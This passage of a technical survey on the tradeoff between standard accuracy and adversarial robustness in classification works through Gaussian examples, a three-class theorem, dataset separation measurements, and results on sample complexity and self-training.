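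Dobriban and colleagues prove that this classifier is the best linear one. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) uses the shifted-means argument from the l2 case to show that this classifier is the best of all classifiers, whether or not the classes are balanced. Here the attacker moves the class means to ν and -ν, which changes no coordinate by more than ε. By the same argument, the optimum is unique, so the accuracy gap has a single value.

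Take equal classes with μ = (2, 0.5). The Bayes classifier weights the coordinates 4 to 1 and has a standard risk of 1.96%. Its robust counterpart depends on the budget:

| Budget ε | Optimal robust weights ν | Standard risk of the robust classifier | Robust risk of the robust classifier | Robust risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1.8, 0.3) | 1.99% | 3.40% | 3.45% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 2.28% | 6.68% | 7.28% |
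| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.28% | 15.87% | 19.80% |

At ε = 0.5, the robust classifier drops the second coordinate. Standard risk rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, and robust risk falls from 7.3% to 6.7%. Raising ε to as much as 2 doesn't widen the accuracy gap, because there is no other weak feature to drop. The benefit of the robust classifier keeps growing, to almost four percentage points at ε = 1.

The gap is small because the second coordinate adds little to the first. If we replace it with 400 weak coordinates, each with a mean of 0.1, and set the budget to 0.1, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of only 0.23%. The robust classifier ignores the weak coordinates, so its standard risk is again 2.28%, nearly ten times as high. But its robust risk is 2.9%, compared with 9.0% for the Bayes classifier. This example is the Gaussian version of Tsipras and colleagues' result.

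### When the gap disappears, and how fast it grows

When the classes are balanced, the two classifiers have the same threshold, so a conflict can arise only if they weight the coordinates in different proportions. Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from every mean, so it preserves the proportions exactly when all the non-zero means have the same absolute value. For example, at any budget between 0 and 1, there is a conflict for μ = (1, 0.99) but not for μ = (1, 1).

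Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove this condition and call the symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice". Some conflict is therefore almost certain, and the important question is how large it is.

For small budgets the gap grows with the square of ε. Suppose that every |μᵢ| is at least ε and positive, and let s be the vector of their signs, so that ν = μ - εs. Only the part of s perpendicular to μ turns the classifier. By Pythagoras, its squared length is

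C = d - (Σ|μᵢ|)²/|μ|²

where d is the number of coordinates. The angle between ν and μ is about ε√C/|μ| for small ε. A classifier at an angle θ from μ has standard risk Φ(-|μ| cos θ), and cos θ is about 1 - θ²/2 for small angles. Doubling a small budget thus doubles the angle and quadruples the gap. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove bounds of this form:

Cε² exp(-|μ|²/2) / (3√(2π)|μ|) ≤ gap ≤ 2Cε² exp(-|μ|²/8) / (√(2π)|μ|)

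Both bounds hold when ε is at most |μ|²/(2Σ|μᵢ|) and at most |μ|/(2√C). The lower bound also requires every |μᵢ| to be at least ε. For μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the bounds put the gap between 0.02 and 0.48 percentage points, and the true gap is 0.03. A sharper version of the upper bound gives 0.10.

The exponential factors make the gap shrink very quickly as the classes separate. Doubling the means to (4, 1) while keeping ε at 0.5 reduces the gap from 0.31 to 0.0002 percentage points. If ε doubles too, the gap is still only 0.0013 points. But standard risk is also tiny in this last case, so the robust classifier makes about 70% more ordinary errors than the Bayes classifier, compared with 16% more before the doubling.

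Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the unavoidable loss can be negligible in many applications if ε is small enough. This depends on C, which can grow with the number of coordinates. With a budget of 0.1, the gap is less than a hundredth of a point in the two-coordinate example, where C is 0.53, but two points with 400 weak coordinates, where C is about 180. They specify that the gap remains negligible in high dimensions when √C stays in proportion to |μ|. Pictures have thousands of coordinates, so a small budget per pixel is not enough to show that the loss must be small.

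### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent. The covariance matrix Σ describes the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The Bayes classifier then has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it favours coordinates with little noise and uses correlations to cancel noise.

The general result of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues has a simple interpretation. Among all shifts v that change no coordinate by more than ε, the attacker chooses the one that makes the classes hardest to tell apart, which means minimising

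(μ - v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ - v)

The optimal robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the shifted means, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ - v) and the usual bias of q/2. When the coordinates are independent, each weight is the soft-thresholded mean of that coordinate divided by its variance.

Correlation can make the conflict much larger. For example, suppose two equally common classes have μ = (1, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it carries no information about the label on its own, but it predicts much of the noise in the first. The Bayes classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, which reduces the standard risk from 15.9% with the first coordinate alone to 4.8%.

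With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the optimal robust classifier ignores the second coordinate. Its standard risk is therefore 15.9%, 11 points above the Bayes classifier's, and its robust risk is 30.9%. The Bayes classifier has a robust risk of 43.4%, because the attacker can move both coordinates in the directions that most increase its risk.

There is no conflict exactly when every coordinate that the Bayes classifier uses has a mean of the same absolute size c, where c exceeds ε, and each mean has the same sign as its weight. Unused coordinates may have smaller means but not larger ones. A coordinate with mean zero that helps only by cancelling noise therefore always violates the condition.

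### Why l2 attack can turn the classifier too

Under l2 attack the direction stays fixed when all coordinates are independent and equally noisy, but not in general. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a compact proof for equal classes, crediting the characterisation itself to earlier work. If ε is smaller than |μ|, the optimal robust weights are

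h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the one non-negative number for which τ|h| = ε. For independent coordinates with variances λᵢ, the Bayes weights are μᵢ/λᵢ and the robust ones are μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). The attack has the same effect on the best weights as adding variance τ to every coordinate.

If all the variances are equal, this shrinks every weight by the same factor and the direction doesn't change. Otherwise it shrinks the weights on the coordinates with the smallest variances most, because the added τ is large relative to those variances. The Bayes classifier relies heavily on those coordinates, and an attacker can exploit a large weight however little natural noise the coordinate has.

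Kumano proves that, for any positive budget below |μ|, the robust classifier loses standard accuracy exactly when μ has components in eigenspaces of Σ with at least two different eigenvalues. For independent coordinates, this means that at least two coordinates with non-zero means have different variances. The condition is slightly narrower than Σ not being a multiple of the identity. For example, with μ = (1, 0) and variances of 1 and 4, there is no conflict, because neither classifier uses the second coordinate.

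Whether a given distribution creates a conflict can therefore depend on the norm. Suppose μ = (1, 1) and the coordinates are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. An l-infinity attack creates no conflict, because the means are equal in size. An l2 attack with a budget of 0.54 changes the best ratio of the weights from 4:1 to 5:2, which raises standard risk from 13.2% to 13.7%. For μ = (2, 0.5) and equal variances, there is a conflict under l-infinity attack but not under l2.

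Kumano mainly studies whether a trained network can learn the optimal robust classifier. The network is a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It receives labelled examples of a new classification task along with an input to classify, and it adapts to the task without changing its parameters. The tasks are randomly rotated copies of one pair of Gaussian classes. With enough layers, an adversarially trained transformer approaches the lowest possible robust risk on new tasks as the numbers of training tasks and labelled examples grow. Its standard accuracy stays below the Bayes classifier's even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless μ meets the condition for no conflict.

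Kumano's synthetic experiment used 100 coordinates, of which ten carried information and had ten different variances, with an l2 budget of 0.8. The formulas above give the best possible results for this distribution, which we can compare with those of ten-layer transformers trained on 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (calculated) | 99.3% | 5.4% |
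| Transformer after ordinary training | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Optimal robust classifier (calculated) | 94.3% | 77.8% |
| Transformer after adversarial training | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The adversarially trained transformer is within half a point of the optimum on both measures. Its standard accuracy is about five points below the Bayes classifier's, and almost all of that gap comes from the data distribution. Ordinary training did not fully reach the Bayes classifier, and the robust accuracy it produced varied by 13 points from run to run.

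Kumano also trained ordinary non-linear transformers with six layers to separate pairs of image classes absent from training, with attacks applied to a compressed version of each image. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Nobody knows the optimal classifiers for these images, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in standard accuracy is due to the data and how much is due to training.

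### Turning the boundary and moving it

Class imbalance moves the classifier's threshold, while weak features turn its direction. Both happen when a distribution has unequal classes and unequal means. Take μ = (2, 0.5) with variances of 1 and an l-infinity budget of 0.5 again, but let class +1 make up only 20% of the data. The middle row of this table uses the robust direction, which ignores the second coordinate, with the threshold that gives it the lowest standard risk:

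| Classifier | Standard risk | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 1.50% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Robust direction, best standard threshold | 1.74% | 95.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 1.79% | 93.8% | 99.3% |

Turning the boundary accounts for 0.24 points of the accuracy gap and lowers accuracy on both classes, because the classifier now uses less information. Moving the threshold on the first coordinate from 0.35 to 0.46 adds only 0.05 points to the gap, but it lowers minority accuracy by a further 1.3 points and raises majority accuracy slightly above its original level.

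## The conflict as a fact about the data: a rare third class

An attack on two Gaussian classes can move or turn the boundary between them, but the optimal robust classifier still predicts both classes as long as the attack budget is below half the distance between their means. With three classes whose means lie on a line, a much smaller budget can make the optimal robust classifier stop predicting the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues study this case under l2 attack. Their classes -1, 0 and +1 have independent coordinates with variance 1, and the mean of class 0 is at the origin. As with two classes, only an input's position t along the line of means carries information about its class.

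### A region too narrow to protect anything

In their opening example, the outer classes each make up 35% of the data and the middle class 30%. Put the means at -1, 0 and 1 and let the budget ε be 0.4. At t = 0 the middle class is the most likely, so the Bayes classifier predicts it there, and in fact everywhere between -0.35 and 0.35. A classifier that drops the middle class and splits the line at 0 is slightly less accurate but much more robust:

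| Classifier | Accuracy on middle class | Accuracy on outer classes | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 27.1% | 74.3% | 60.2% | 42.0% |
| Middle class dropped | 0% | 84.1% | 58.9% | 50.8% |

The Bayes classifier's middle region is 0.69 wide, so every point in it is within 0.35 of a boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can push any input out of it, so the region adds nothing to robust accuracy. It also makes the outer classes easier to attack. An input of class +1 is safe only above 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75, whereas without the middle region it would be safe above 0.4.

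The same reasoning applies to any middle region narrower than 2ε. No input in such a region is safe from attack, and extending the neighbouring regions over it makes their inputs safer. Whether to answer 0 at t = 0 therefore depends on whether 0 should also be the answer across a wide enough stretch around it.

Frank proves a general version for two classes with densities on a line. Every optimal robust classifier is equivalent, up to degeneracy, to one whose intervals are all more than 2ε wide. If the data fill a single interval and neither class is ever certain, a larger budget can't increase the number of intervals. In Frank's strip example, where the rare class lies between -1/4 and 1/4, the best region for that class shrinks as the budget grows. At ε = 1/8 the region is exactly 2ε wide, and at larger budgets, predicting +1 everywhere is optimal. So a region can vanish abruptly with only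 two classes if one lies in the middle of the other.

### The three-class theorem

Let the outer means be -a and b, and let π₋, π₀ and π₊ be the shares of the three classes. An interval classifier outputs -1 up to a threshold c₋, +1 from a threshold c₊, and 0 in between. Dobriban and colleagues find the most robust interval classifier for ε < min(a, b)/2.

If π₀ is at most α\*√(π₋π₊), the best interval classifier drops the middle class. Both thresholds then equal

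(b - a)/2 + ln(π₋/π₊)/(a + b - 2ε)

which is the optimal robust threshold for the two outer classes alone. If π₀ is larger, the classifier keeps the middle class, with thresholds more than 2ε apart:

c₊ = b/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)/(b - 2ε)

c₋ = -a/2 - ln(π₀/π₋)/(a - 2ε)

Each of these is the optimal robust threshold for the middle class and one neighbour. When the thresholds are at least 2ε apart, no middle-class input can reach both outer regions, so minimising the robust risk splits into two separate two-class problems. When they are closer than that, an adversary can cause every middle-class input to be misclassified, and moving the thresholds closer together always lowers the robust risk.

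The cutoff α\* is the value at which dropping and keeping the middle class have the same robust risk. It depends on the budget, the spacing of the means and the ratio of the outer classes, and it has no simple formula. It is unique because the advantage of keeping the middle class grows steadily with that class's share once the two thresholds in the formulas are more than 2ε apart.

Never predicting the middle class is a local optimum of the robust risk even when it isn't the best choice. A procedure that lowers the robust risk by making small adjustments to the thresholds will close the middle region if that region starts out narrower than 2ε, however common the middle class is.

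An l-infinity attack also changes which features matter. For outer means at -μ and μ, the best interval classifier that drops the middle class soft-thresholds the coordinates of μ by ε, just as with two classes. The best one that keeps the middle class soft-thresholds them by 2ε, because neighbouring classes are only half as far apart. With μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the second coordinate therefore gets weight only if the classifier drops the middle class.

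### Means at -1, 0 and 1

If the outer classes are equally common, the thresholds without an attacker are ±(1/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)), and the Bayes classifier predicts the middle class only if its share exceeds 23.3%. With an attacker, the thresholds become ±(1/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)/(1 - 2ε)). At ε = 0.4, the logarithm is multiplied by five, so a middle class twice as common as each outer class has the same thresholds as one 32 times as common would have without an attacker.

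The cutoff at this budget is the share π₀ that solves

(1 - π₀) Φ(0.6) = π₀ [2Φ(c - 0.4) - 1] + (1 - π₀) Φ(0.6 - c)

where c = 1/2 + 5 ln(π₀/π₊). The left side is the robust accuracy without the middle class, and the right side is the robust accuracy with it. The solution is 42.0%, with thresholds of ±2.34.

| Share of middle class | Middle region, Bayes classifier | Middle region, optimal robust classifier | Accuracy gap |
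|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 0 points |
| 30% | -0.35 to 0.35 | none | 1.3 points |
| 33.3% | -0.50 to 0.50 | none | 2.8 points |
| 41% | -0.83 to 0.83 | none | 8.2 points |
| 43% | -0.91 to 0.91 | -2.56 to 2.56 | 12.0 points |
| 50% | -1.19 to 1.19 | -3.97 to 3.97 | 9.5 points |

As the middle class's share increases, the Bayes region widens smoothly from zero, but the robust region jumps from zero to a width of 4.7 when the share crosses 42.0%, extending well past both outer means. This jump raises accuracy on the middle class from 0% to 98% and lowers accuracy on the outer classes from 84% to 9%.

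Robust accuracy is 42.1% on both sides of the cutoff, barely better than the 42.0% that a classifier gets by always answering 0. With a budget this close to half the distance between neighbouring means, an attacker can remove most of the information that separates the middle class from the others. Standard accuracy falls from 48.8% to 46.4% across the cutoff, compared with 57.9% for the Bayes classifier. At the cutoff itself, the two classifiers are equally robust, so the one that drops the middle class is the better choice because its standard accuracy is higher.

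The word "rare" is a little misleading here, since the middle class is the largest of the three, at 41%. The optimal robust classifier still never predicts it, because it lies between the other two classes and an attacker can push its inputs out in both directions.

Equal class sizes therefore don't prevent a conflict. Dobriban and colleagues write in their summary of results for two and three classes that "balanced classes experience no tradeoff". This holds for two Gaussian classes with equal spreads, but their theorem contradicts it for three such classes in a row. With a third of the data in each class, the Bayes classifier is the most robust interval classifier only for budgets up to about 0.09. Above that, dropping the middle class is more robust. At ε = 0.4, dropping it raises robust accuracy from 38.6% to 48.4% and lowers standard accuracy from 58.9% to 56.1%.

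### Whether an interval classifier is the best of all

The theorem compares only interval classifiers. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that none of the more complicated classifiers is more robust, and they prove this in two situations.

One proof holds for any class shares but not for all classifiers. It covers classifiers that never predict the middle class and those whose regions for -1 and +1 are more than 2ε apart. It uses the isoperimetric argument from the two-class case to show that, for each such classifier, some interval classifier has no higher robust error on any of the three classes.

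The other proof covers all classifiers but requires the middle class to be rare enough. It uses the shifted-means argument, with an attacker who moves both outer classes towards the middle by ε and leaves the middle class alone. In the example, with ε = 0.4, the means become -0.6, 0 and 0.6. If the middle class makes up at most 29.5% of the data, the Bayes classifier for these shifted classes never predicts it, and the classifier's standard risk on the shifted classes equals its robust risk on the original data. No classifier can then have a lower robust risk. The middle class in the example makes up 30% of the data, just over this limit.

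Neither method extends to the remaining cases. The paper's counterexample to the isoperimetric method uses class shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, a budget of 0.3, and an odd classifier that answers -1 below 1, +1 from 1 to 2.15, 0 from 2.15 to 4, and +1 above 4. No interval classifier matches its robust accuracy on all three classes at once. The example does not refute the conjecture, because the odd classifier's overall robust risk is 71.1%, compared with 49.5% for the best interval classifier.

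The paper's counterexample to the shifted-means method uses three equal classes, again with ε = 0.3. However the attacker shifts the three means, the Bayes risk for the shifted classes is at most 0.49, which is below the robust risk. The paper gives the lowest robust risk of an interval classifier as about 0.56, but that is the risk when the classifier keeps the middle class. Dropping the middle class lowers the risk to 0.495. This is still slightly above the bound on the Bayes risk, which is 0.491 before rounding, so the counterexample holds.

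The paper leaves the conjecture open, but a short argument that it does not contain proves it. Begin with data that have a single coordinate, so that a classifier cuts the line into labelled intervals. Any interval of width 2ε or less protects nothing and can join a neighbour. Now suppose two neighbouring intervals are out of order, for example +1 on the left and 0 on the right, meeting at a point b. Weight each class's density by its share. The density of class +1 relative to class 0 rises steadily with t, which leaves two possibilities:

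- If class +1 is at least as dense as class 0 at b, it is denser everywhere to the right of b. Relabelling the right-hand interval as +1 then raises robust accuracy, because the protected part of that interval now counts for a denser class, and class +1 inputs within ε of b become safe too.
- If class 0 is denser at b, it is denser everywhere to the left, and relabelling the left-hand interval as 0 raises robust accuracy in the same way.

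Every relabelling removes a boundary, so the process ends with an interval classifier, whose labels run in the order -1, 0, +1, possibly with some missing. A classifier could switch labels infinitely often, but only finitely many intervals wider than 2ε fit into any bounded stretch, and the probability outside that stretch can be made as small as we like. The paper's odd classifier switches from +1 to 0 at 2.15, where the weighted density of +1 is 2.6 times that of 0. Relabelling the stretch from 2.15 to 4 as +1 lowers the robust risk from 71.1% to 66.6%.

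With more coordinates, no classifier is more robust than the best interval classifier, whatever the class shares. If an attacker can move inputs only parallel to the line of means, an input's position in all other directions stays fixed, and this position has the same distribution in every class. At each such position, the classifier acts on a single coordinate, and its robust accuracy is at most that of the best interval classifier. The same is therefore true on average over all positions. Letting the attacker move inputs in any direction can only lower a classifier's robust accuracy further, but it doesn't hurt the interval classifier, because its boundaries are perpendicular to the line of means. The argument also works for more than three Gaussian classes on a line.

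### Means that don't lie on a line

When the means form a triangle, the Bayes regions are wedges, and neither the theorem nor the argument above applies. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that for balanced classes with means at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one. They state no limit on the budget ε, but the conjecture fails once ε exceeds half the distance between two means, because a classifier that always predicts the same class is then more robust.

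They extend the conjecture to any regular polygon, where it needs a stricter limit on the budget. For example, four equal classes could have means at the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the centre, with a budget of 0.6, which is less than half the distance between neighbouring means. The Bayes classifier then has a robust accuracy of 29.4%, while a classifier that predicts only two opposite classes reaches 32.8%, because, as on the line, giving some classes no region makes the others safer.

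A classifier that chooses its answers randomly, with probabilities that depend on the input, may do even better when there are more than two classes. In *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) prove that an optimal robust classifier exists for any number of classes if it may assign probabilities to the classes. With two classes, a classifier that gives each input a single class can do just as well, but they note that this may not hold with three or more.

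Three points are enough to show why. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.55. The attacker can move any two of the inputs to a common point, but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer at a given point can therefore be robust on only one input, so its robust accuracy is at most 33%. A classifier that answers at random can give each input's class with probability 1/2 at every point within 0.55 of that input. These probabilities never add up to more than 1, because no point is within 0.55 of all three inputs. The expected robust accuracy is then 50%.

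## The conflict as a result of limited data and training

Nearly all the distributions considered so far have overlapping classes, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Photographs may be different, since a picture of a dog is rarely also a picture of a cat. If real image classes lie far enough apart, a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists, and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy only because it fails to find that classifier.

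### Distances between image classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* supports this view with measurements on four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of ImageNet classes). For each image, the paper measures the l-infinity distance to the nearest image with a different label. If this distance is above 2ε, an attack that moves each image by at most ε cannot make the two identical.

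| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε, though the SVHN figures exclude three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with two different labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. The distances would also exceed twice the larger budgets that are common elsewhere, 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet.

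The paper then proves that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a smooth classifier can label every input correctly, even after a perturbation smaller than r. The classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest possible member. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the input's own class is still the nearest. The classifier is smooth because its scores, which are the distances divided by r, change by at most 1/r for each unit the input moves.

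Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion by reasoning alone. Researchers choose perturbation budgets so small that people don't notice the changes, so people are already both accurate and robust classifiers. This is a good argument that high robust accuracy is possible, but it doesn't quite rule out a conflict. A network might beat people on unchanged pictures by using patterns that people can't see, and it would lose that advantage under attack.

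When images of different classes are close together, we can calculate how much error an attacker can force. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the fact that no classifier can be robust on two images of different classes that are within 2ε of each other. Suppose we link every such pair, then choose as many links as possible that share no image. If we can choose M links, every classifier makes at least M robust errors. By a classical theorem on matchings, there is also a set of M images that includes at least one image from every linked pair. Without that set, all the remaining images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so some classifier can be robust on all of them and make exactly M errors. With two classes of 2,000 images each and M = 100, the lowest possible robust risk on the sample is 100/4,000, or 2.5%.

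Bhagoji and colleagues compute a lower bound on robust risk for one pair of classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under l-infinity attack, the classes are so well separated that the bounds are of little interest. Under l2 attack, adversarially trained networks have a higher robust risk than the bound, and the gap grows with the attack budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 stops converging at budgets above 1.5, three times the usual 0.5. Because the networks and the bound are compared on the same training images, the gap reflects a failure to fit the data rather than to generalise from it.

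### Separated samples from overlapping classes

These measurements describe finite samples, which can be well separated even when the distribution is not. For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have 3,072 independent coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each coordinate has variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and -0.03 in the other. The Bayes classifier has 95.2% standard accuracy, but an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.03 can move both means to zero, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

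If we draw 1,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair from different classes will almost certainly be more than 3.9 apart, which is 65 times the 2ε required for the separation argument. This is because, with thousands of noisy coordinates, any two inputs differ a lot in at least one of them. The sample therefore looks perfectly separated, and the matching bound computed on it is zero, even though the conflict between accuracy and robustness is severe.

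A matching bound computed from a sample is too low on average, because the best classifier for a sample can be tailored to that sample. So a positive bound is evidence of a real limit, but a bound of zero is very weak evidence that no limit exists.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the distribution. It argues that close pairs are at least too rare to appear in test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. The test set in the Gaussian example also has no close pairs. Some classifier is perfect on that test set, but constructing it would require already having the test labels.

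Photographs are not Gaussian noise, and the human argument still suggests that their classes are distinct. Other kinds of data can fail even the sample test. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that in five of 13 datasets, some examples with very similar features have different labels. Separating the classes in these five would require removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. In most of the five, the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

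### How many examples robustness needs

Even if a perfect classifier exists, a training procedure has to find it from examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93% under attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network is flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, so the difficulty is in generalizing to new ones. Its standard accuracy dropped 16 points between training and test images, compared with only 6 for an ordinary network.

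*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains how robustness can require many more examples than standard accuracy. It uses two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Each class mean is at distance √d from the midpoint between the two means, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or -1, and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier.

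For a concrete case, let d be 10,000, let every mean be +1 or -1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 6. The l-infinity budget is 0.5. All the means have the same absolute size, so a learner who knew them would face no conflict and could reach almost 100% on both measures. A learner who has to estimate them gets approximately these results:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
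|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 86% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When the classifier is trained on a single example, each weight is its true value, +1 or -1, plus an error that is typically about six times as large. On a new input, these errors mostly cancel out over 10,000 coordinates. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker pushes every coordinate against its weight, which exploits the wrong weights as fully as the right ones. Training on more examples shrinks the errors and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

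Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in their model, every learning algorithm needs more examples for robust accuracy than for standard accuracy. One example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but with fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any algorithm is barely above 50%. The theorem assumes that the means come from a normal distribution with variance 1. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of each mean is typically of size √n/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can shift the inputs by exactly these estimates and remove all the information the learner could use to classify them. For a fixed limit ε on the attacker's shift, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the dimension d.

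Linear classifiers can need more data for robust accuracy than for standard accuracy even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data that a linear classifier can separate with a large enough margin that a perfectly accurate and robust linear classifier exists. It proves a lower bound on robust error that grows with the dimension, while the number of examples needed for standard accuracy on the same data doesn't.

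The right kind of classifier can sometimes avoid the need for more data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, each coordinate is either +1 or -1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. The number of examples a linear classifier needs to be robust grows almost in proportion to d. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or -1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. No comparably simple step exists for colour photographs, whose pixel values vary continuously.

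These theorems explain low robust accuracy on new inputs, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In the Gaussian table, standard accuracy is excellent from the start.

### How correct examples can raise standard error

Raghunathan and colleagues show how adding correctly labeled examples to a small training set can worsen predictions on unchanged inputs. They study linear regression with a noiseless target, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. When several sets of weights fit the training data exactly, the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

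Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, θ₃) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The learner gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero, so only the first is wrong. If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the minimum-norm solution sets each to 1/2. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error of 1/2 in the second.

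Whether this helps depends on how much the coordinates vary in the data. If the coordinates have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to

1 × (1/2)² + 10 × (1/2)² = 2.75

Adding one noiseless example with a correct target nearly triples the standard error. The learner favors short weight vectors regardless of direction, but mistakes in the second direction matter ten times as much. Extra correct examples could never raise the standard error if the coordinates all had equal variance. They also couldn't raise it if the training inputs covered every direction, because the learner would then recover the true weights exactly, so the conflict in this model comes entirely from too little data.

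Raghunathan and colleagues use a curve-fitting problem to illustrate how adversarial training can have the same effect. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie roughly on a straight line. An ordinary smooth fit gives that line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point, with unchanged targets, forces the curve to be flat around each point, and a smooth curve that meets this constraint ends up far from the staircase where there are few points.

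In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the number of labelled images increased, which is what one would expect if a shortage of data causes much of the loss.

### Self-training with unlabelled data

This diagnosis suggests a remedy in robust self-training, which several groups had proposed earlier to raise robust accuracy. An ordinary model trains on the labelled data and then labels many unlabelled inputs. The robust model trains on both sets, learning to agree with the ordinary model on typical inputs and to keep its predictions constant when inputs are perturbed.

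For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training removes the conflict. The true weights are among the weight vectors that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under any allowed perturbation. Self-training picks the one of these vectors whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's, with squared differences averaged over the data. This is a projection onto a flat set that contains the true weights, so it cannot move the model further from them. The standard error therefore cannot exceed the ordinary model's, and since perturbations don't change the predictions, the robust error equals the standard error.

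On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The fair comparison is between models that had the same images. Without the unlabelled ones, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points; with them, by 4.6 points. Extra data thus removed about two fifths of the loss while raising robust accuracy by almost 13 points. The theorem's promise of no loss at all did not carry over to networks at this budget, although at small budgets self-training gave better standard accuracy than ordinary training on the labelled images. (Later work has gone further with larger models and generated images.)

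The effect of robust training on standard accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Ordinary techniques against overfitting help less. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tests dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, the robust network with the highest standard accuracy reached 95.2%, 1.5 points below the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy after adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2%, still almost nine points below ordinary training. The paper concludes that the tradeoff is a consequence of current training methods, but most of the loss in standard accuracy remained in its own CIFAR-10 experiments.

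### When more data widens the gap

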